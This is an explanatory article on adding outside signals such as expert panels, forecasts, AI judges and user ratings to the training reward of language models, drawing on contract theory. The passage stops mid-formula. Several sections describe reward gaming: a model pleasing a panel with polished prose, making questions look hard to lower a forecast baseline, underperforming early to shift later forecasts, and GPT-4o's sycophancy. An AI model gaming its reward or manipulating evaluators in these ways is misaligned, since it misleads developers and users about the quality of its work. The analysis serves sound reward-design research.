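# Using outside evaluators and forecasts in the reward of a trained AI system

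## What external signals are and where they enter training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a grader returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the system to make actions that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, use it after an earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. The grader can be a program that runs tests, a person, or a second model that imitates people's judgements. No grader captures everything the developer wants, so developers look for other sources of judgement to add, such as users, expert panels, outside testing bodies, forecasts, and market prices. Such a source may carry information that the grader lacks, but it may also become another number that the system learns to raise in ways nobody intended.

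### How reward changes a system

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its response. For a language model it amounts to a probability for each response the model might give to a prompt, and training by reward moves those probabilities. The standard objective, which *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) sets out in its account of training on human feedback, is to find the policy that maximises

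average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two possible answers to a political question, a slanted one that it gives with probability 0.9 and a neutral one that it gives with probability 0.1. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. The developer uses those values as the rewards and sets β to 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each starting probability by e raised to the power (reward/β), which gives 2.45 for the slanted answer and 0.74 for the neutral one, then rescales the results to add up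 to one. The probability of the neutral answer rises only from 0.10 to 0.23, so the user still gets the slanted answer about three times out of four, despite preferring the neutral one.

If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the formula gives the neutral answer a probability of 0.69, and the user's average satisfaction goes from 1.23 to 1.69. The size of the gap between rewards therefore matters as well as their order, and the effect of a reward also depends on what the model already tends to do. Real training only approximates the formula. Wang and colleagues warn against making the gap very large, because a model that moves very far from its starting point can get a high reward with inferior or incoherent output.

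### A research assistant and its graders

Suppose a developer is training a research assistant that helps people make decisions. A town council asks whether to convert its bus depot to electric buses, and the assistant returns a short report with factual claims and a recommendation. The developer's grader checks the claims and returns the share that the sources support, as a number between 0 and 1. This number is the base reward, which the system trains on before the developer adds other signals.

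The developer wants reports that leave people better off when they act on them. This benefit is the report's true value, and no available signal measures it fully. Accuracy is mostly a means to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a common fault of reward functions, which is that they mix what people want for its own sake with people's beliefs about how to get it.

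An external signal is a judgement, score or forecast from a source other than the developer's existing grader. The developer of the research assistant is considering two. A panel of transport experts could score each report's usefulness from 0 to 1, or a forecaster could state the probability that the recommendation will succeed if the council follows it. The figures below are invented.

| Report | Accuracy check | Expert panel | Forecast |
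|---|---|---|---|
| A: a correct list of facts, little help with the decision | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B: a few slips, but it deals with the council's real problem | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C: report A again, in much better prose | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

On accuracy alone, A beats B. If the developer adds the panel's score with a weight of 0.5 (the factor that multiplies a signal before it is added to the reward), A totals 1.13 and B totals 1.30, which is the order the developer wanted. But C totals 1.33 and beats both, though it helps the council no more than A does. This is an example of influence, where the system raises a signal without raising true value. C's better prose doesn't change the forecast here, but an assistant could raise that too, for instance by recommending something so modest that it can hardly fail.

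Whether a signal counts as external depends on what the developer already trains on. A developer who already trained on the panel's scores would regard the accuracy check as the external signal. An external signal also need not be independent of the assistant. An AI judge built from the same underlying model counts as external but may share many of the assistant's blind spots.

### Kinds of signal

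| Signal | For the research assistant | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the council official | within minutes |
| Paid raters | contractors compare two reports using a written guide | within days |
| AI judge | a second LLM scores the report for usefulness | within seconds |
| Third-party test | an outside laboratory tries the assistant on its own private questions | once per version of the model |
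| Evaluators' forecast | each panel member gives a probability that the advice will work | with the panel's scores |
| Statistical forecast | a model fitted to past depot projects predicts the final result from first-year costs | after a year |
| Market price | the price of a contract that pays out if the conversion stays within budget | for as long as people trade |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the most familiar of these signals. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company uses such ratings of ChatGPT's responses to teach its models how to behave. Thumbs ratings, a rater's comparisons and panel scores are all judgments of the report itself, and there may never be a fact that shows them wrong. Forecasts and prices concern an event, so the outcome eventually shows how accurate they were, at least if the council follows the advice.

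### Where a signal can go

The most direct way to use an external signal in training is to add it to the reward as a weighted term. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on 25 April and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

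A signal can also serve as a training target, the answer a model learns to reproduce. Because experts are slow, the developer of the research assistant might collect five thousand panel scores and train a second model to predict them. Errors in either direction count against the second model, so it gains nothing by guessing high. The developer usually then adds the second model's predictions to the assistant's reward, which trains the assistant to raise them.

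The developer can also subtract the signal from the reward as a baseline. Panels may score every report on bus depots generously because the subject is easy, and subtracting the typical score for the question corrects for this. In the formula above, such a baseline doesn't change the final policy. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the political example leaves the probabilities at 0.77 and 0.23, because the rescaling cancels it. In practice, a baseline can make learning from a limited sample steadier. The baseline must be the same for every response to a given prompt. If it is a forecast that someone makes after reading the assistant's first draft, a worse first draft lowers the baseline and raises the reward.

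The remaining uses come after training. A developer can use a signal to choose among several finished models or to decide whether to release one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers found the new GPT-4o model slightly "off", but good results in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, persuaded OpenAI to launch it. A held-back signal is one that the developer keeps out of training so that it can still test the trained system. The testers' unease could have served as one, but OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight. Selection, like training, puts some optimization pressure on a signal, which matters when a developer chooses between training on it, selecting with it and holding it back.

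### The developer as principal

Economists model problems like this with a principal and an agent. The principal, such as an employer, wants something done. The agent, such as an employee, chooses how to act and bears the burden of the effort. The principal cannot see the action, only a result that depends partly on luck, and so can pay only by results. The contract is the rule that links results to payments. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) extends the idea to grading, where an evaluation rule works as a contract because the people it grades put their effort where it improves the grade. In training, the developer is the principal, the trained system is the agent and the reward is the contract.

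Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give a numerical example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. An agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a serious effort at a cost of 2. If it does nothing, it produces nothing. Moderate effort produces a result worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. Serious effort produces a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and a result worth 1 otherwise.

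Suppose the principal pays 1 for the lesser result and 3 for the better one. Moderate effort then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after costs. Serious effort earns 2.67, or 0.67 after costs, so the agent chooses moderate effort and the principal keeps 2. If the principal stops paying for the lesser result, both levels of effort leave the agent with 0.5. On the usual assumption that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, it now chooses serious effort and the principal keeps 3.5. The payment for the lesser result had made moderate effort more attractive than serious effort. A developer who adds a signal to a reward faces the same hazard, because the signal's effect depends on which behaviour it makes relatively more attractive.

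All of this assumes that the principal can write a sensible contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward design resembles the harder case that lawyers and economists meet in practice, where contracts are incomplete. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People do not write such contracts because they cannot think of every circumstance, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some facts, and the parties sometimes prefer to leave a gap and fill it once they know more. Each reason has a counterpart in training. Designers overlook side effects, engineering time is limited, some rewards cannot be implemented with current techniques, and developers plan to revise the reward later. On their view, misspecified rewards are therefore routine, and the task is to design well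 despite them.

When a contract cannot cover everything, economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who then cares about all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether, similarly, a system that tags photographs on a social network should also earn reward for the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in keeping employees, and the absence of bad publicity. This comes close to the idea of an external signal. Those quantities would probably have reflected the harm when Google's software labelled black people as gorillas, which a narrow score for tagging could miss, but they are only very distantly related to any single tag. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a warning from multitask models: when reward measures only some dimensions of behaviour, rewarding those strongly can damage the rest.

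Law, custom and the prospect of blame fill gaps in human contracts, but not in a trained system's reward. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The contrast is weaker for a language model, because its training text includes a lot about such norms, but knowing a norm is different from having been rewarded for following it. An expert panel partly fills the gap, as a third party that judges after the event what the reward left out.

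### Where a trained system differs from an employee

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that an agent "is someone you pay to assist you", but nobody pays a system in training. Its reward is an entry in a computation, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that rewards for AI agents can be both free and unbounded. In the example from Dütting and colleagues, the principal spends 2.5 on average to get serious effort, and the agent keeps 0.5 of that after costs. An employer would not raise the payment from 3 to 30 for a result worth 7, but a developer could set a reward of 30 without spending any money. Serious effort would then be worth 23 to the agent and moderate effort 14, whereas under the payment of 3 the two are tied. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* explains that economists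 measure the principal's losses from a badly aligned agent in "agency rents". That measure is of little use when the payments are free. The loss in training is the gap between what the system does and true value.

Real money is involved once a company sells a trained system's work. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models such agents as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agents with the firms that provide them. The payments in this model are for a service, and are separate from the rewards used to train the system.

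Training also differs from employment in how it treats risk. Most employees dislike a wage that swings with luck, so a contract has to shield them from, say, a recession that ruins a good marketing campaign. The training objective counts average reward, so an even chance of 0 or 2 is as good as a certain 1. Some of the economics already fits this, since Dütting and colleagues assume that neither side minds risk. Results that depend on an agent's dislike of risk have to be reinterpreted before they can be applied to training. The developer still needs more samples to learn from a noisy signal, but doesn't have to compensate anyone for the noise.

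A useful report does not tire the research assistant more than a useless one. In training, the KL penalty takes the place of the agent's effort by limiting movement away from the starting policy. In the example from Wang and colleagues, raising the probability of the neutral answer from 0.10 to 0.23 takes a divergence of about 0.07, while raising it to 0.69 takes about 1.00, roughly fourteen times as much. A behaviour therefore takes less divergence to make common if the starting model already shows it often, however much work it would be for a person. If the assistant already writes smoothly and seldom asks what the council is trying to achieve, pleasing the panel with smooth prose takes less divergence than learning to ask.

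A model in training is also graded far more often than an employee, who may get one review a year. A training run that samples 16 reports for each of 100,000 questions uses its grader 1.6 million times. If one report in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the grader, the run will produce about 16 such reports and reinforce the exploit each time. No expert panel can read 1.6 million reports, so developers train a model to grade in the panel's place, and that model's mistakes matter more than the experts' own.

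### Whether the system has to want the reward

A basic objection to comparing reward with wages is that employees want their wages, while a trained system may not want its reward. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not assume it does. In the methods he discusses, reward is a signal that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and he suggests calling it a "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations at work at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists and still have no reason to seize it.

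Turner accepts that training selects for systems that get high reward, but denies that this shows they will mainly pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that mainly pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot scores only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects.

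Turner's argument is a good reason not to infer a system's motives from its reward function. It is a weaker objection to the economic models, which only need to describe which behaviour the reward favours. Bergemann and colleagues offer such a reading, in which "AI preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable enough, one can represent them as if they maximised something, whatever is going on inside the system. Turner still finds it useful to consider which policies training selects, mostly to identify possible failures and then examine their mechanisms. His point about correlates also helps in thinking about external signals. The accuracy check selects equally for useful and useless reports, provided they are accurate. Adding the panel narrows the selection to accurate reports that experts find useful, including reports that only look useful to them.

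Steven Byrnes does not share Turner's view of motives. In *Reward Function Design*, he expects learning to make a system's motivations fit the reward more and more closely, until the system exploits errors in the reward, including errors in human feedback. He is writing mainly about a brain-like kind of AI that nobody has built yet. The disagreement may not matter much for predicting what happens during training, because an assistant that has learned a habit of polished prose and one that seeks the panel's approval will both produce report C.

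The two assistants could behave differently after training. *Two notions of a goal* observes that when a system's training has a cut-off, learning stops and only the pursuit of goals in action continues. With the panel gone, the first assistant would presumably keep writing polished reports out of habit, while the second might look for whoever now gives approval. A developer cannot determine which of the two they have trained from a model of what the reward favours.

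## Checking whether a signal adds information

A signal is worth adding only if it carries information that the base reward lacks. Economists studying wages and insurance made this idea precise in the late 1970s. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, independently derived the informativeness principle. If a contract already pays on one measure, the principal gains from adding a signal exactly when the signal carries information about the agent's action that the measure does not. In statistical terms, the signal belongs in the contract unless the existing measure is a sufficient statistic for the action.

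### Sufficient statistics

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about the quantity of interest. Suppose the research assistant either reads its sources closely or skims them, and the accuracy check returns only a pass or a fail. Close reading earns a pass 80% of the time and skimming 60% (these figures are again invented). A pass is therefore 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, times as likely after close reading as after skimming. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass indicates close reading.

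Suppose an AI judge sees only the result of the check, and gives a good grade to 90% of passes and 20% of fails. The assistant then gets a good grade 76% of the time when it reads closely and 62% of the time when it skims, so the grade is correlated with how the assistant works. But the probability of getting both a pass and a good grade is 0.72 after close reading and 0.54 after skimming, a ratio of 1.33, which is the same as for a pass alone. The check is a sufficient statistic here, so the judge's grade adds no information to it.

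An expert panel that reads the report itself adds information beyond the check. Among reports that pass the check, the panel approves 70% of those that come from close reading and 30% of those that come from skimming. A report passes and is approved with probability 0.56 after close reading and 0.18 after skimming, a ratio of 3.1. It passes and is rejected with probability 0.24 after close reading and 0.42 after skimming, a ratio of 0.57, so the combined result is evidence of skimming despite the pass.

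Holmström's condition for a useless signal covers all such cases. A signal y adds nothing to an existing measure x if the probability of seeing x and y after action a can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a), so that y and a never appear in the same factor. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives an example from insurance, in which a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows. Once the insurer knows that there was a break-in, it learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss. The best policy therefore has a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

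Holmstrom proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it is free to collect and use. This is because making pay depend very slightly on the signal improves incentives while adding negligible risk. His result doesn't show how large the value is, so an informative signal may still not be worth its cost.

The principle assumes an employer who cannot see the worker's action. In training, the developer has every report but doesn't know how good each one is. The test is therefore whether the signal adds information about a report's true value beyond what the base reward provides.

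### Where the principle fails

Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may not help if the principal has already settled on a limited type of contract, such as a linear one. A training reward that is a weighted sum of signals is linear, so it can have the same problem. Suppose a flag marks reports for which the accuracy checker could open only some of the sources, and that the missing sources make its score noisier without changing the average. The flag is informative, because the developer should trust the score less when a report is flagged. But giving the flag a fixed weight doesn't help, because adding half a point to every flagged report doesn't make the check more reliable. To benefit from the flag, the developer would have to use it to change the weight on the accuracy score.

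Another gap is that the original proof considers only small departures from the action the principal wants, while the agent may be tempted by a very different one. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, describe a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or put the firm's cash into a far-fetched project that suits his own research interests. A record of his hours in the office would reveal shirking. But if he is tempted by the far-fetched project instead, the record is useless, because he will be at his desk either way. Similarly, a log of the sources the research assistant opened would distinguish close reading from skimming, but not from reading everything and then writing a polished list of facts. The developer therefore has to know what the system is likely to do instead of the wanted behaviour.

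Chaigneau and colleagues also construct a signal that is informative about every alternative but has no value. In their example, two alternatives tempt the agent equally. Paying more when the signal is high deters one but makes the other more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. This requires an exact balance, and they prove that randomly chosen probabilities and costs almost never produce it. A developer can probably disregard this exception, though not the one about office hours.

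Limits on pay are a more practical problem. *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2026) studies a manager who does not mind risk, cannot earn less than zero, and cannot gain more than a dollar from an extra dollar of output. The best contract pays him nothing below a threshold and every dollar of output above it. Evidence about his effort cannot lower a payment of zero or raise one that is already at its limit. A signal can only move the threshold, and it has value only if it is informative about effort given that output is above the threshold.

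A developer who uses capped rewards or pass marks is in a similar position. If every report that fails the accuracy check gets a reward of zero, the panel's opinion of those reports has no effect on the reward, however perceptive it is. The developer could save the panel's time by sending it only the reports that pass, or could use a signal to move the pass mark. In Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2022), *How should performance signals affect contracts?*, signs of poor conditions, such as a weak year for the whole industry, lower the threshold for payment. For the assistant, this would mean a lower pass mark on harder questions.

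### What noise costs

The classical theory puts a price on noise because employees dislike risk. In the simplest version, the agent has one task and the contract pays a weight α for each unit of a measured result. The result is effort plus noise with variance s. An effort of e costs the agent c·e²/2, so the agent works until the extra cost, c·e, equals α. The risk in the pay costs the agent another r·α²·s/2, where r is the agent's aversion to risk. The weight that gives the two sides the most to share is

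α = 1/(1 + r·c·s).

With r = 0.5, c = 1 and s = 5, the best weight is 0.29. It falls as the agent's dislike of risk (r), the cost of effort (c) or the noise in the result (s) rises. If r = 0, the best weight is 1, however noisy the result is.

Training by average reward corresponds to r = 0, so the risk premium disappears. A further signal can still help by changing which behaviour earns more reward on average, as the panel does when it favours useful reports. The signal would be unnecessary if the developer could do the equivalent of selling or renting the firm to the agent, which Holmström explains is enough to get the right effort from an agent who does not mind risk. The developer cannot do this, because the reward would have to be the true value.

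Noisy rewards also require more samples in training. The number of samples needed to estimate an average reward is the variance divided by the square of the standard error the developer will accept. At a variance of 5, a standard error of 0.1 takes 500 samples. With fewer samples, training reinforces more reports that scored well by luck. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, explains that noisy rewards lead to noisy estimates of the direction in which to adjust the model, which makes training less stable.

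Random audits affect an employee and a trained system differently. Holmstrom observed that a principal can save money by checking a precise signal only occasionally, and that very rare checks may be enough if penalties can be severe. A developer could deduct 1 point from every skimmed report, or 100 points from a random 1% of them, and the average deduction would be the same. The trained system doesn't demand extra pay for the added risk, as an employee would. But the variance of the deduction rises from 0 to 99, so estimating its average to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 9,900 skimmed reports.

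In the wage model, the principal responds to noise by lowering the signal's weight. But if a trained system has only one reward, halving its weight doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because it halves the differences between the rewards for good and bad reports along with the noise. (It does strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward.) When the developer adds a noisy signal with weight w to an existing reward, the signal adds w² times its variance to the total variance, so noise is still a reason to keep that weight low. Signals that the system can influence need a different calculation, which the next section covers.

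### Filtering out luck

A signal can be useful even if the agent has no effect on it. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in a component he does not maintain. If the employer can find out which component failed, the better contract pays him more when the failure was outside his control. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016) gives a similar example of a company manager. She does not affect the share prices of other firms in her industry, but comparing her firm with them removes some of the good and bad luck from her pay.

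The research assistant's score depends partly on which question it happens to receive. Suppose the score is the sum of the assistant's effort, the effect of the question's difficulty, and noise. An easy question might add 2 points to any report, and a hard one might take 2 away. If the effect of difficulty has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, then the score for a given effort has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the difficulty of the question.

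A forecaster reads each question in advance and estimates its difficulty, with an error variance of 1. All the errors are independent. If the developer subtracts b times the forecast from the score, the variance becomes

4(1 − b)² + b² + 1.

The variance is lowest at b = 0.8, where the remaining difficulty contributes 0.16, the forecaster's error 0.64 and the original noise 1, for a total of 1.8. Subtracting the whole forecast would leave a variance of 2, because it would also bring in all of the forecaster's error. With the variance at 1.8, a standard error of 0.1 takes 180 samples instead of 500. In the wage model, with r and c as before, the same filter would raise the best weight from 0.29 to 0.53.

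How much the variance falls depends on the quality of the forecast. With an error variance of 16, the best b is 0.2 and the variance falls only to 4.2. Filtering can also remove information the agent should respond to. Holmström warns against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay because, although they do not set the price, their investment decisions should take it into account. Similarly, if the assistant may pass hard questions to a human expert, a reward that fully corrects for difficulty gives it less reason to do so.

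### Forecasts as baselines

In reinforcement learning, this forecast is a baseline. The best baseline, or very nearly the best, is the average reward that the current model would earn on the prompt, and a forecast of difficulty is an estimate of that average. A baseline that is the same for every response left the best policy unchanged in the political example. It also adds nothing to the average training step, because the probabilities of all the responses must add up to one. If a step raises the probability of the neutral answer by 0.01, it must lower that of the slanted answer by 0.01. With a baseline of 3 for both answers, the baseline contributes −0.03 + 0.03, or zero. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) contains the general proof.

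If the baseline is 1 for the neutral answer and 3 for the slanted one, its contribution is −0.01 + 0.03. The step looks 0.02 better than the rewards justify, and training shifts towards whichever response has the lower baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) states that, given the prompt, the baseline must be independent of the response it helps to judge. It may depend on other responses. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes a common method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one with the average reward of the rest.

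*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) shows that, for a fixed number of responses and a given baseline, training is least noisy when every response answers a different prompt. A reasonably accurate forecast made before the model responds lets the developer sample each prompt fewer times and cover more prompts.

*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a forecast with a few observed results to set a baseline. A separate, frozen model first predicts the average reward on a prompt, where success counts as 1 and failure as −1. The system being trained then makes four or more attempts. The method ignores a gap between forecast and results that chance could easily explain, and relies more on the results as the gap grows. If the forecast is 0.5 and two of four attempts succeed, for an average reward of 0, the baseline stays at 0.5. If the forecast is 0.8 and all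 four fail, the results get 92% of the weight and the baseline is −0.86. The method also assigns each additional attempt an explicit penalty for the computing it takes, and makes the attempt only if the expected reduction in error outweighs that penalty.

The observed results affect this baseline, so it is not fully independent of the responses. Zhang and colleagues accept a small bias in return for less noise. They prove that the bias is at most one divided by the square root of the number of attempts, and they report gains of more than 10% over a standard method on mathematical tests. Accepting this bias seems reasonable when it has a known limit and shrinks with more attempts.

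Choi and colleagues trained a small predictor to read a language model's internal states and estimate its chance of solving a mathematics problem. In their full method, the model answers each problem twice, and the baseline for each answer comes from the internal states behind the other one. Training with this method raised the model's average score on seven sets of mathematics problems from 25.8 to 50.1. When the baseline came from the same answer it helped to judge, the average was only 40.7.

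That version used one answer per problem instead of two, so the comparison is not exact. But a third version also used one answer, with a predictor that saw only the problem, and it averaged 47.5. Letting the predictor read the answer being judged therefore hurt performance, even though it gave the predictor more information.

Some researchers have tried baselines that depend on the action, correcting for the bias this introduces. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined several of these methods on common test problems in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the learned baselines did not reduce variance more than an ordinary baseline did. They also read the published code and traced the reported gains to implementation details that differed from the methods described in the papers.

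### When the system can move the forecast

Suppose the forecaster in the worked case reads the assistant's opening exchange with the council as well as the question. The assistant could then lower the forecast by asking for figures the council is unlikely to have, or by describing an ordinary depot as unusually complicated. Each point the forecast drops adds 0.8 to the reward, so an assistant that moves it from 1 to −1 gains 1.6 points without improving the report.

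This is influence. Unlike the forecaster's honest errors, it does not average out over many questions, because the system earns the 1.6 points each time it makes a question look hard. A larger sample only makes training more likely to produce this habit.

The simplest protection is to set the forecast before the assistant acts. This may not be enough if the assistant handles a series of questions and trains on the total reward. A forecaster that sees early results will lower its later forecasts after a poor start, so the assistant can gain by doing badly at first. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the forecaster from seeing earlier results in the same series, or stop crediting early responses with later rewards.

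### Testing a signal on real outputs

A developer can measure whether a signal adds information by using a sample of outputs with trusted outcomes. These are judgements of true value that are too slow or expensive for training but good enough to check against. For the research assistant, they might come from a team that spends two days on each of 300 reports, or that follows up with the councils a year later. The developer predicts the outcomes from the base reward alone, then from the base reward and the signal together. The developer then compares the errors on reports that were not used to fit the predictions, because almost any extra signal will appear to help on the reports that were.

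Suppose the accuracy check has a correlation of 0.5 with the trusted outcomes, so it explains 25% of their variation. An AI judge and an expert panel each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same outcomes.

| Signal | Correlation with outcomes | Correlation with accuracy check | Variation explained together with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Expert panel | 0.4 | 0.2 | 34% |

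Although the two signals look equally good on their own, the panel adds nine percentage points to the accuracy check, while the AI judge mostly repeats that check and, at least in a linear prediction, adds nothing to it. A sample of 30 reports is too small to separate a useful signal from a weak one, because the standard error of a correlation of 0.4 is then about 0.15. With 300 reports, it is about 0.05.

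If a signal is meant to change which reports the reward favours, the test should compare reports on the same question. A forecast of a question's difficulty may predict outcomes very well across different questions, because reports on easy questions turn out better. But the forecast is the same for any two reports on one question, so it cannot show which is better. A difficulty forecast should be judged by how much variance it removes from the base reward, as in the fall from 5 to 1.8.

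The choice of reports matters as much as their number. As the office hours example shows, the sample should include the behaviour that the system is likely to adopt instead of the one the developer wants. If all 300 reports are either careful or careless, the panel may tell them apart well and still misjudge report C, the list of facts in excellent prose. The developer can ask people to write reports like C, or can train a trial version of the assistant on the signal and collect what it produces. Even then, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss an exploit that appears once in 100,000 reports.

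A developer who tests a signal before training has to repeat the test during training, because training changes the model's outputs and rewarding a signal can weaken its correlation with true value. *V0* (2026), which introduced the kind of forecaster that Zhang and colleagues use, set aside responses from each stage of a training run for this purpose. Choi and colleagues rechecked their predictor every 40 training steps by sampling eight new answers to each test problem. Its accuracy held up throughout, but they were also retraining it on the model's latest answers.

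Both projects could easily repeat the test because a program could mark the answers. The research assistant's developer has to pay for two days of work on each report, or wait a year. As a practical compromise, the team could assess a smaller batch of reports at several points during training. Some would be chosen at random and the rest from those the signal scores highest, where a new way of pleasing the panel would probably show up first.

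## Setting the weight of a signal the system can influence

Under the informativeness principle, a free signal that adds information should get some weight. But the classical theory assumes the agent makes a single choice, such as how hard to work. The research assistant can raise the panel's score in several ways, only some of which help the council. Multitask models address this problem. In these models, the reward covers only part of what the agent does, and the best weight on an informative signal can be small or even zero.

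### Rewarding one task among several

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the narrow skills on the tests, and preferred a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right, even when good output measures exist and the agent responds strongly to pay.

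In their model, the agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the principal's benefit and the agent's cost both depend on all of these efforts. The principal sees only noisy signals, and pays the agent a fixed sum plus a weight for each unit of each signal. The best weights maximise the benefit minus both the agent's cost and the cost of the risk in its pay, given that the agent will choose the efforts that suit it best. In the main case, the agent's cost depends only on its total attention across tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

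Holmström later described a version with two tasks. A salesperson affects both the quantity sold, which the firm measures exactly, and the firm's reputation, for which it has only noisy customer feedback. If the tasks don't compete for time, the firm should pay the full value of each sale and somewhat less than full value for good feedback. If they do compete, the firm should also lower the commission on sales. The salesperson then loses less commission by spending time on reputation, and a small cut from the full rate costs the firm almost nothing. If the salesperson splits a fixed amount of attention between the tasks and the firm needs both done, the weights on sales and feedback have to be equal, and both have to be low because the feedback is noisy. If the firm cannot measure reputation, the best commission is zero. The salesperson may still work for a fixed wage, because people often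 prefer some activity to none.

Suppose each of the research assistant's reports has room for 1,000 words, which can go to checkable facts or to the council's own problem. Rewarding only accurate facts will train the assistant to fill the report with them, and a lower weight on accuracy will slow this down. But the case for a fixed wage applies only loosely to training. A system with no reward stays at its starting policy, so giving no reward is acceptable only if the starting model already deals with the council's problem fairly well. Equal weights also work differently in training, because an employee who earns the same from either task can do whatever the employer asks, while an assistant rewarded equally for either keeps the split it started with.

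In training, the developer does not have to compensate the system for bearing risk, but the problem remains. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion, because the problem also arises when the principal cannot observe the benefit well enough to pay for it directly. The developer likewise cannot observe true value well enough to reward it directly.

Dividing the tasks between models may work better than adjusting the weights for one model. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, with two agents, each task should belong to only one of them, and that the tasks that are easiest to measure should go to the same agent, who then gets stronger incentives. A developer could similarly train one model to check facts, with a heavy weight on accuracy, and another to advise the council, with light weights on everything. Accuracy would no longer compete with advice in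 the same model, but the developer would still lack a good reward for the advice.

### Where a measure points

A precise measure can still reward the wrong things. George Baker (1992, 2002) and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) analysed this problem by comparing the directions of two gradients. The gradient of a measure lists how much the measure rises with a little more of each activity, and the gradient of true value does the same for true value. The more closely the two gradients align, the more useful the measure is.

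In a simple case from Holmström, the principal values only activity 1, but the measure counts activities 1 and 2 equally, so activity 2 is manipulation. Suppose each activity costs the agent half the square of its amount. If the principal pays α per unit of the measure, the agent does α of each activity. The principal's benefit is α and the total cost is α², which leaves a surplus of α − α². A rate of 1 leaves no surplus. The best rate is 0.5, which gives a surplus of 0.25, whereas a principal who could pay for activity 1 alone would get 0.5. The gradients of the benefit and the measure are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. With costs like these, the share of the ideal surplus that the principal can get is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, in this case one half.

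A performance score can be highly correlated with profits and still reward the wrong activities. A booming economy may raise both a firm's profits and a manager's score, even if the activities that raise the score do little for profits. The score's value as an incentive depends on how the agent's own activities affect both the score and profits.

Manipulation can also do direct harm. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and he judges that the damage to its reputation was by far the largest loss. He notes that such an activity should enter the principal's benefit as a large negative term.

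### A model with three directions

The following model applies these ideas to the research assistant. It is a simple illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers above. Training can move the assistant's behaviour in three directions: quality that the base reward sees, such as accuracy (a), quality that only the panel sees, such as usefulness to the council (b), and influence on the panel, such as polished prose (m). All three start at zero. The developer cares about

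true value = a + b − d·m,

where d is the harm from a unit of influence. Polish that makes a weak recommendation more persuasive, for example, would have a positive d. The developer trains on

reward = a + w(b + k·m),

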